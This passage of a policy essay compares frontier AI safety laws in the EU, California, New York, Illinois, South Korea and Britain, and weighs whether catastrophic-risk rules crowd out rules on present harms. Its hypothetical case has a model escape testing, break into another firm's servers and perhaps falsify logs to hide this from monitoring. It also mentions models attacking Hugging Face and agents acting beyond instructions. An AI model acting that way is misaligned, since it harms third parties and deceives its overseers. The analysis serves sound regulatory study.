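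These exceptions work better for present harms than for catastrophic risk. If a hiring system violates applicants' rights, the ministry can step in after the first cases and protect later applicants. But a developer that never tested its model for help with biological weapons would face no investigation until serious harm had occurred, even though Article 32 is meant to make developers look for such dangers beforehand.

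A critic writing for IAPP accuses the government of deliberately weakening the law by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach. According to ministry documents quoted by the critic, the grace period is meant to have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The government also changed the name of the law's main oversight body from the National AI Committee to the National AI Strategy Committee, which the critic sees as a shift from oversight to growth.

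The government has been fairly open about that priority. Two days before the law took effect, a ministry official named Kim said its aim was "not to stop AI development through regulation", according to CoinGeek. Kim called the law a foundation for further discussion and admitted it was imperfect. The Act's statement of purpose refers to people's rights and dignity, their quality of life and national competitiveness, but not to extinction. The separate treatment of the largest models implies a concern with severe risk, but a concern only with accidents and lost jobs could also explain that clause.

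### Britain's promise of binding rules

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and, in the same sentence, a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. After Labour won, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, repeated the first promise in weaker words, saying ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. Computing's *King's Speech promises regulation of 'the most powerful AI technologies'* reported that the speech included no specific AI bill.

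In 2025 UK ministers put off AI legislation in favour of a broader bill that would also cover copyright, but that bill did not appear. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 announced 37 bills, none of them to regulate AI, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. One bill would temporarily relax existing rules so that businesses can test AI products.

The summer's incidents renewed attention to AI regulation. By October Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, had a seat at the cabinet table. Yet the government couldn't agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should address, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

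When Narayan announced several measures on 12 October, he compared the moment with 1833, when Britain created its first factory inspectorate because earlier laws protecting child workers had gone unenforced. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) says the government's responsibility "begins with protecting people from new social harms". His first examples are a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and a planned social media ban for under-16s. The government has therefore acted on the manifesto's promise about deepfakes but not on the one about frontier developers.

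Narayan's written statement to Parliament the same day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), begins with fraud, nudification tools and cyberattacks, then turns to AI agents that act beyond their instructions. Officials would plan a response to serious incidents involving agents and consider how to get companies to report near misses. The government was also using frontier models for its own defence, and two pilot programmes had found and dealt with 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments.

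None of this put a duty on developers. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan told companies they should not release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, and promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The announcement mentions loss of control, but neither it nor the statement to Parliament mentions extinction.

### The AI Security Institute

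Britain's main contribution to frontier safety is the AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023. Its more than 100 technical specialists examine what advanced models can do and whether their safeguards work, sometimes before release. In October it was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Britain has no legal right to access the most powerful models before release, so the institute depends on companies to provide access. Narayan told Parliament that ministers had spent several weeks talking to developers and the US government to "retain access" to these models.

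*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, points out that the institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that a company will provide a model, disclose an incident, or act when its own safety assessment differs from the government's. Suppose the institute's testers found a way round the filter that stops a model from helping with pathogens, and the developer thought the problem too minor to delay the launch. The testers could explain why they disagreed but could not stop the release. If ministers then criticised the company publicly, it could refuse to share its next model.

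A company that cooperates willingly may offer its engineers' help and early versions of its safeguards, while one under a legal order might provide only what the order requires. The institute could keep these informal arrangements and also have the power to demand access when a company refuses.

The MPs want much more than a right of access. They found ten gaps in British law, including no mandatory incident reporting, no safeguards when companies train and use models internally, and no power to stop a release. They also want stronger protection against irreversible releases, mainly of open-weight models, and better rights for victims and whistleblowers. They want the government to decide how much risk is acceptable and answer to Parliament for it, whereas SB 53 leaves that decision to the companies.

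### The government's case against a British law

On 30 November Burnham told MPs that countries must agree on a principle that humans always retain control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). That principle implies a concern with the worst outcomes but does not specify them. Six days later his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He argued that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, and that Britain could lose access to their technology if it adopted rules alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He said an AI law was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, 2026).

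Reynolds's worry has some basis. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. A company might also give up the British market more readily than the much larger European one.

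But Britain reached 7 per cent without a frontier AI law, so something else must have caused those delays. Even if the AI Act accounts for the whole difference between Britain and the EU, it affected about one release in 25. The leading American developers have kept selling their models in Europe and California, where they must already publish information about those models and report serious incidents. A British law requiring similar information would give them little reason to leave. Reynolds's argument is stronger against a power to block releases, which would be worth having only if ministers were prepared to go without some models.

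The government is also seeking powers over AI companies through an amendment, proposed in October, to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as energy and healthcare. Smith, who opposes the amendment, says it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models, with penalties for refusal. But Smith also says a developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier, for example because an energy company or data centre used its model. That is narrower than a general power over frontier AI and might not cover a dangerous model that no essential service relied on.

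The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was still before Parliament on 28 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). If ministers gain the power to require testing for suppliers to hospitals and power companies, it will be hard to argue that Britain can't require any testing on its own.

The government is relying on other countries for wider rules. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and Narayan has said that AI will be a central focus. The MPs are already collecting evidence on a possible international convention for that year. To be effective, it would need the support of the United States and China, whose companies make most of the strongest models.

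## How the laws and bills compare

The table compares the five enacted laws with California's vetoed SB 1047 and the three bills before Congress. It uses the July version of the FRONTIER Act. It omits Britain, which has no frontier law, and China, whose binding review isn't aimed at frontier models. A dash marks a deadline missing from Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the federal bills.

| Law or bill | Who must comply | Which risks count | Outside testing | Incident deadline | Who can stop a release |
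| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP, or of models the Commission designates | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, and others the developer identifies | Yes, with two exceptions | 2 to 15 days | European Commission |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP that cost over $100 million to train | Mass casualties, $500 million in damage, or comparable harm | Yearly audit | 72 hours | A court, if the attorney general asks |
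| SB 53, California | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Optional | 15 days | Nobody |
| RAISE Act, New York | As in California | As in California | Optional | 72 hours | Nobody |
| SB 315, Illinois | As in California | As in California | Yearly audit from 2028 | 72 hours | Nobody |
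| AI Basic Act, South Korea (safety duties) | Developers at or above 10^26 FLOP | Risks throughout a model's life, with no minimum size | None in Article 32 | None in Article 32 | The science ministry can order corrections |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties as revenue and spending rise | As in California, plus help with cyber weapons | Yearly audit, and a licensed verifier for the largest | 72 hours | Secretary of Commerce |
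| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier developers | Dangers to public safety, infrastructure and national security | Government evaluators inside each company | – | Secretary of Commerce |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Developers of advanced models | The sponsor cites rogue agents | Independent verifiers | – | The regulator, by withholding approval |

The bill's text and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) both give 72 hours as the usual deadline in Illinois, although CSIS gives 15 days. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and how good its internal controls are, rather than testing the model. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

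### Case one: a break-in during testing

Suppose it is 2028 and all five laws are in force. A developer with $2 billion in revenue has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and plans to sell it in all these places. During an internal test, the model enters another firm's servers and causes $40 million in damage, but no deaths or injuries.

The developer is large enough for all five laws to apply. SB 1047 would have covered it too. Its training run is two and a half times the size of the 67-million-chip-hour example used earlier, so it would have cost more than the bill's $100 million minimum at any price above 60 cents per chip-hour.

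| Law | Is the break-in reportable? | To whom, and by when | Who can halt the release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Probably, if the Act applies during testing | AI Office, within 5 or 15 days | European Commission |
| SB 53 | Only if the model deceived its developer | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Nobody |
| RAISE Act | Only if the model deceived its developer | An office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Nobody |
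| SB 315 | Only if the model deceived its developer | The state emergency agency and the attorney general, within 72 hours | Nobody |
| AI Basic Act | Article 32 sets no deadline for a report | – | The science ministry, if a corrective order went that far |
| SB 1047 | Probably | Attorney general, within 72 hours | A court |

The result is the same in all three states because they define a "critical safety incident" in the same words. Nobody took the model's weights, the loss of control injured nobody, and the $40 million in damage is a twenty-fifth of the amount that would make the event a catastrophe, so deception is the only remaining ground for reporting. The developer has nothing to report if the model got out through a software flaw the developer had overlooked. If the model falsified its logs to hide the break-in from the monitoring system, the developer may have to report it, but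 only if the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The exception for tests designed to bring out deception probably wouldn't apply, because this test had a different purpose.

New York and Illinois therefore gain nothing here from having a much shorter deadline than California. The definition of a reportable incident matters more, and it can take years to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and that the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled four years later.

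New York's original text would have been more useful. Its list of incidents, which the National Law Review summarises, included a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls". SB 1047 had a similar list, which also included a model acting without a user's request. An incident counted under SB 1047 only if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, but a model that broke into a company by itself would probably meet that test.

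The states might still hear about the break-in. Large developers must send them summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The victim could also file a report, because all three states must accept reports from the public, though officials don't have to review them. If the developer had promised in its safety framework to isolate its tests and didn't, it could be fined up to $1 million in California, or up to $3 million for a repeated violation in New York or Illinois. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute, or about $33 million at $2 per chip-hour, if a breach of its duties had caused the damage.

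In the EU, a developer has five days to report an incident it classifies as a cybersecurity breach and fifteen days to report one it classifies as harm to property. According to Kodama and Chen, a developer that signed the Code must also send a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident. But some lawyers think the Act excludes models still being tested. If they are right, a developer would not have to report an incident involving such a model to the AI Office.

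In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires only such things as names, addresses, major owners and contacts. The rule resembles a licence, but officials don't decide whether the model is safe, and a developer that fails to file pays $1,000 a day. The bill also lets New York's new office write rules requiring more information, including about what happened after an incident. New York could therefore fix some gaps without waiting for its legislature, whereas California's emergency office has no such general power.

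The break-in would therefore not let any of the three states halt the release under these laws. California's attorney general could try using older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, as in the lawsuit against OpenAI, but a court would have to agree.

### Case two: a smaller model that is equally dangerous

Suppose a firm with $200 million in revenue releases a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It is as good at breaking into servers as the model in case one.

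SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 and South Korea's safety duties do not cover this case, because the firm used only half the compute needed for them to apply. SB 1047 would have applied only if the firm had spent that compute fine-tuning a larger model that the bill already covered. The FRONTIER Act has the same gap.

Only the EU's law covers this model. Its compute is five times the EU threshold, and the law's stricter tier applies regardless of the firm's revenue. The firm must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it and report serious incidents, and the Commission can restrict or recall it. If the firm doesn't offer the model in the EU, none of the five laws imposes these duties.

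The firm's low revenue makes no difference for a model of this size, but it would for a larger one. If the firm trained a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, it would have only the lighter duties that SB 53 places on developers with revenue below $500 million.

California's legislators acknowledged this gap in the findings of AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which state that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that the state may then need another law. CSIS describes two earlier provisions that would have addressed the gap but were dropped. A draft of SB 53 would have had the attorney general propose a remedy to the Legislature if smaller developers became dangerous, and a draft of the RAISE Act would have covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute.

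By Epoch AI's count of models in May 2026, the EU threshold covers about 18 models and the American one covers three. Many of the additional 15 are probably no more dangerous than models already in wide use, yet their developers have to do the same work. Requiring evaluations and incident reports from these developers seems acceptable, but licensing would be harder to justify.

### Procedure and power

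CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and found the same four measures in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws a de facto national standard. The laws also allow each state to let developers follow a federal rule on incident reports instead of its own, if the federal rule is at least as strict. This weakens the objection that state laws create a patchwork of different requirements.

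The texts agree partly because a few people influenced more than one of them. Bengio supported SB 1047 and then helped lead the drafting of the EU's Code, and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the Code and the California Report. The same few companies also commented on nearly every text. Most had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so a law requiring one changed little for them. The agreement is therefore good evidence that developers can tolerate these measures, though it is only weak evidence that they prevent disasters. CSIS calls the measures a "minimum common denominator".

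Legislators agree much less on requirements that would take a decision away from the developer. California added outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. New York dropped a similar requirement, while Illinois kept its audits. In an analysis that ended in June 2026, CSIS also found that shutdown requirements had lost support. A month later, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and Congress and Newsom's office have since considered shutdown requirements again.

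*The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a post about the draft that became the FRONTIER Act, distinguishes "visibility" bills from "control" bills. Under a visibility bill, the government learns about a danger but can't prevent a release. All three state laws are visibility laws. The July FRONTIER Act mostly is too, although it lets the Secretary of Commerce intervene in an emergency. The EU has both, at least on paper.

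Control can also fail when the regulator has too few staff. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal for compulsory testing by CAISI that would let a developer release its model if CAISI missed a deadline. Such a rule would restrain developers only when CAISI had enough staff to finish testing on time.

### From extinction to 50 casualties

In 2023 hundreds of experts warned of the risk of human extinction from AI. None of the five enacted laws defines the risks it covers in terms of extinction, and the three American laws set the threshold for those risks at 51 deaths or serious injuries.

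Over about two years, lawmakers added measures of harm to the dangerous abilities described in Biden's order. The order gave three examples of such abilities: help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks and evasion of human control. SB 1047 then added a threshold of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later described that bill as an attempt to prevent the catastrophic harms "that many experts have warned of". By mid-2025, a draft of SB 53 set the threshold at 100 casualties or $1 billion. The final law lowered the casualty threshold to 50, and New York, Illinois and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act adopted the same figures.

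SB 53's three routes to catastrophe are close to Biden's three examples, so their link to the warnings is fairly clear. The link is less clear for the numerical thresholds. Fifty people is about one 160-millionth of the world's population, and a legislator thinking only of extinction would have had no reason to prefer a threshold of 50 to one of 100. The choice makes sense only if legislators also had large accidents and attacks in mind.

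The lower threshold still covers extinction, since an event that killed everyone would kill more than 50 people. It also has practical advantages. A court can count casualties and damage, but no court would be left to hear a case after extinction. An insurer can write a policy for $1 billion, which is well within the roughly $20 billion of commercial cover that Trout thinks one company can buy. And people who consider extinction far-fetched can still vote for the law.

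Some supporters still cite the risk of extinction. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to the Senate about "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". They asked for binding government standards, independent evaluations and respect for stronger state laws. Someone concerned only about smaller risks, such as a $1 billion cyberattack, could ask for the same measures.

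But a single threshold treats very different dangers alike. Suppose a developer finds two risks in a model:

- a 1-in-100 chance of an accident that kills 60 people, or 0.6 expected deaths;
- a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people, or 80,000 expected deaths.

SB 53 doesn't require the developer to give more attention to the risk of extinction. The developer might even argue that it can ignore that risk, because the law covers only a "foreseeable and material risk" and a 1 in 100,000 chance is small. The expected harm is more than 100,000 times greater, but the law doesn't say that severity can make up for low probability. The EU's Code handles this better because it requires developers to estimate both the likelihood and severity of each harm, though they still choose their own limits.

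The threshold also fits some versions of the warnings poorly. The damage must come from a single incident, but people could lose control gradually as they hand more decisions to many AI systems, without any one event killing 50 people. The threshold also treats disasters the same whether or not society can recover from them. Destroying a billion dollars' worth of servers counts as catastrophic, even though insurers could pay to replace them.

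The most serious loss is in incident reporting. Reports of near misses are the useful ones for an irreversible disaster, but three of the four kinds of reportable incident in the state laws require that harm has already occurred. In case one, a model left its test environment and attacked an unrelated party, and the developer may not have to tell any of the three states. Legislators could keep the 50-casualty threshold for deciding which risks a framework must cover and still require developers to report every serious escape, whether or not it causes harm.

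## Whether rules on catastrophic risk crowd out rules on present harms

Since 2023, critics have argued that warnings about AI catastrophe take attention and resources away from people whom AI is already harming. Testing this claim would require comparing current protections against present harms with those that would exist without the warnings, which nobody can observe. SB 53's omission of discrimination is weak evidence by itself, because the same legislature may address discrimination in another law, or might never have addressed it even without the warnings.

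Crowding out could happen in at least four ways:

- **Public attention:** people who hear about extinction may worry less about fraud or bias, and put less pressure on politicians to act.
- **Money and staff:** donors and governments may pay people to study dangerous models who would otherwise have worked on present harms.
- **Legislative time:** lawmakers may give frontier bills the hearings and votes that they would have given to, say, a bill on hiring tools.
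- **Definitions:** lawmakers may define risk so narrowly that companies can comply without changing products that already hurt people.

### The critics of 2023

Gebru, Bender and two colleagues (2023) replied to the pause letter on 31 March 2023 in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. The letter had cited their 2021 paper, usually called "Stochastic Parrots". They agreed with some of the letter's requests, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They blamed longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology that "ignores the actual harms resulting from the deployment of AI systems today". The harms they listed were the exploitation of workers and the taking of other people's data to build AI products, an explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

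They also disliked talk of "powerful digital minds", because it makes a program look responsible for what its builders do. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model architectures, and to hold them responsible for their products' output. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

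The statement was unfair in one respect, because the signatories of the pause letter did raise propaganda, job losses and liability for harm. But they asked to halt only systems more powerful than GPT-4, which would have left every existing product on the market.

The 2023 *Nature* editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" took the same side, concluding that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply that quotes this line, mainly argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

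On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, organised the letter with the campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The signatories, who included Amnesty International, the American union federation AFL-CIO and Mozilla, called the summit a "closed door event" that focused on "remote" existential risks while people were already losing jobs because of an algorithm or being unfairly profiled when they applied for loans. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, objected to the "domination of AI policy by narrow interests".

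This complaint is easier to check than the one about longtermism. A summit has limited seats, and if the hosts give most of them to governments and AI companies, trade unions and tenants' groups have less say. The signatories still saw a link between the two kinds of risk, writing that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

### Can the two camps work together?

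Before ChatGPT, some researchers had argued that much of the quarrel rested on misunderstanding. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who used a survey in 2016 to argue that superhuman AI was no threat because experts didn't expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Nick Bostrom's argument for the threat had never assumed superhuman AI was close. Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet.

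But Prunkl and Whittlestone also found a disagreement that clearer language won't remove. Some people prefer to work on problems that are certain, others on problems that could be extreme, and few problems are both. People also have different moral views. Someone who thinks society should help the worst off first has a reason to start with discrimination, however likely a catastrophe is.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed that the camps cooperate without settling any of this. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, where people with different principles agree on a particular rule and leave their reasons aside. It suits urgent problems where the underlying dispute won't end soon. For example, one supporter of a law against AI-made disinformation may want to protect the next election, while another wants a society that can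 still reason together when much more powerful systems arrive. Stix and Maas saw similar opportunities to cooperate on military AI, limits on surveillance and manipulation, and norms for publishing research that others could misuse.

Their evidence that unity works comes from earlier technologies. Scientists who opposed anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on specific goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such systems. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled publicly in 2003, which reduced their field to a caricature and may have lost them influence. A few chosen cases can't show that unity is usually decisive, but they suggest that a public split can weaken a field's influence.

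Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement of this kind can break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. It can also settle on a principle, such as "responsible AI development", that is too vague to commit anyone to anything.

### Existential risk from many smaller harms

Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that present harms could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe. Most writers have imagined a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system suddenly takes over. In an "accumulative" catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society over many years until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

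Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made it nearly impossible to agree on facts. Household devices are easy to hack, governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people riot because they no longer trust any source of information, and governments drift into war because they are too busy at home to cooperate. None of the earlier problems would have ended civilisation on its own, but together they left it unable to recover from the blackout.

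One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh answers that those civilisations were far less connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can now become global. This explains why a collapse might spread, but not why it would be permanent. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that this is a reason to build better monitoring, in which bodies in each sector share data about emerging problems and a central body oversees the most advanced models.

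If the argument is right, a legislator who cares only about extinction still has a reason to act against disinformation and mass surveillance. Brauner and Chan made a related argument in a 2023 TIME article, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. But Kasirzadeh's story shows only that a path from present harms to catastrophe is conceivable, and it depends on a huge cyberattack that people worried about ordinary catastrophic risk already want to prevent. The argument also doesn't help much with setting priorities, because almost any harm might weaken society a little. An app that makes fake nude pictures of schoolgirls should be banned because of what it does to them, whether or not it makes collapse more likely.

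### What extinction headlines do to public concern

The best evidence on public attention comes from three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Participants were randomly assigned to read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

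The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely these were within ten years, or how serious they would be.

The existential-risk headlines worked as one would expect on existential risk. They raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. Six of the seven estimates went up instead:

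| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after existential-risk headlines | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Seriousness (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
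| Seriousness (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they tested many hypotheses. Only the first increase has an adjusted p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for evidence of an effect. The single decrease just misses that threshold, and it disappeared in the third experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one picked at random. In that experiment, participants in all groups also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

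Reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people care less about bias or job losses. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes concluded only that talking about distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones.

The experiments have several limits. The participants came from a paid online panel and saw a handful of headlines once, while the public has heard such warnings for years. They could also give every harm a high rating, whereas an editor with room for one AI story may choose an article about extinction over one about a faulty benefits algorithm, and readers may then never learn about the algorithm. Most importantly, Hoes and Gilardi's main results concern public opinion rather than legislation, and lawmakers may neglect a problem even if voters care about it.

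Campaigners on catastrophic risk have their own reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaigning organisations, argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long because people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp, and don't see what extinction has to do with their own lives. They argue that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. In a 2024 California poll that Dean Ball helped to write, a majority still sided with SB 1047 after reading the case for focusing on current harms, which fits the view that voters don't see a strict choice between addressing present harms and addressing catastrophic risk.

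The crowding-out claim is probably wrong for the general public. Nobody has run a comparable test on journalists or legislators, whose attention has more influence on what becomes law.

### Money and staff

Critics of Open Philanthropy's fellowship programme feared that its fellows would steer Congress towards distant risks and away from rules on more immediate ones. Three years later, Congress has passed no law on frontier developers, but it has passed the Take It Down Act, which Donald Trump signed in May 2025 and which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. The laws passed so far don't show that the fellows turned Congress from present harms to catastrophic ones, though the fellows may still have influenced which subjects their offices studied.

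The donors' money also probably would not have gone to present harms otherwise. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote Open Philanthropy's stated preference for AI developments that would "affect more people and more deeply". A foundation with that preference might well have spent the money on preventing pandemics instead of reducing bias in hiring tools.

Public staff numbers, such as the EU AI Office's 40 AI safety employees, are just as hard to interpret, because they show how many people governments have hired to work on the subject but not what those people would have done instead. In the EU, enforcement of the rules for hiring and credit tools will fall mostly to national authorities with their own budgets, so an extra model tester in Brussels does not take a post away from them.

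Competition for skilled people is a more plausible cause of crowding out. Someone who can analyse a frontier model could also examine a welfare agency's fraud-detection system, and governments struggle to hire such people. Some crowding out is therefore likely, but its size is unknown, and private AI companies probably hire far more of these specialists than safety institutes do.

### The laws that states have passed

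American states have had few frontier bills and many laws on other AI issues, roughly the opposite of what one would expect if frontier bills used up legislators' time. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counted 109 AI laws that states enacted between January and 1 July 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025 and 159 in all of 2025.

| Subject | Enacted in 2025 | Enacted or changed in 2026 |
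| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety duties for frontier developers | 2 (California and New York) | 1 (Illinois, signed in July) |
| Companion chatbots and similar products | 2 (California and New York) | 14 by 1 July |
| Health insurers' use of AI | – | At least 6 by 1 July |
| Broad protection against algorithmic discrimination | – | Colorado cut back its 2024 law |

Frontier laws made up about one in eighty of the AI laws passed in 2025, while chatbot laws made up about one in eight of those passed in the first half of 2026. Engine, a group that represents start-ups, also found in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* that chatbot laws far outnumbered any other kind. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 states during the year.

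Most of the chatbot laws have similar aims. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, compared laws in twelve states. Brennen's total is higher because it also covers similar products. Companies generally have to tell users that they are talking to a machine, protect children, and have a procedure for users in crisis, such as those who talk about suicide. They may not present a chatbot as a licensed professional. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

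California and New York were the first states to pass both frontier laws and companion chatbot laws, and each passed them in the same year, so a legislature can do both. But these are large, active legislatures, and they might have done even more about present harms if they had ignored frontier models. A count of laws also doesn't measure how much effort each one took. SB 1047 took up far more of California's political energy in 2024 than most of the 17 AI bills Newsom signed that year.

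The strongest evidence for the critics concerns discrimination, the harm they mentioned most often. Brennen describes a "near total collapse of broad algorithmic discrimination protection" in 2026. California's 2024 bill on automated decisions failed in the same month that SB 1047 passed. The EU has postponed its rules for hiring and credit tools while enforcing those for frontier models.

But Colorado has no frontier law that could have displaced its discrimination law. A more direct explanation is that Trump's December 2025 order against state AI rules had singled out the Colorado law for criticism. Brennen thinks the order may also have drawn state legislators towards child safety by listing it among the subjects the federal government should leave to the states. If so, discrimination lost ground partly to another present harm. Children have advocates in both parties, and job applicants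 often don't know when an algorithm has rejected them.

The states therefore provide little evidence for the claim about legislative time. It could be truer of Congress, where time for votes is much scarcer, but Congress has passed too few AI laws to tell.

### Definitions that suit companies

A company could comply fully with SB 53, a law about catastrophic AI risk, even if its main product was a chatbot that encouraged self-harm in 60 users over a year and all of them ended up in hospital. The company's safety framework would not have to cover these injuries, because they are separate incidents and the chatbot did not help with a weapon, commit a crime on its own or escape anyone's control.

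California's narrow definition does not leave users of companion chatbots unprotected, because another state law covers those products. The critics have a better example in the EU, where discrimination is not among the Code of Practice's four named risks and the rules that should cover it are delayed. The White House's 2026 accord also dropped the promises on discrimination in its 2023 pledges.

Companies sometimes seem to prefer duties about catastrophe to other duties. xAI signed the Code's safety chapter but not its chapters on transparency and copyright. Engine notes that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois frontier law after opposing similar bills. OpenAI also partly blamed its own models for the attack on Hugging Face, which seems to fit the argument made by Gebru and her co-authors.

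Still, Google, Meta and OpenAI criticised or resisted SB 1047, and Meta refused to sign the EU's Code. If catastrophic risk were mainly a convenient distraction, companies should have welcomed strict laws about it. A technology trade association objects to state laws on both present harms and catastrophic risk. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, complains of inconsistent rules and broad liability across chatbots, digital replicas and frontier audits. Companies appear to care more about how much a duty costs them than about which harm it addresses.

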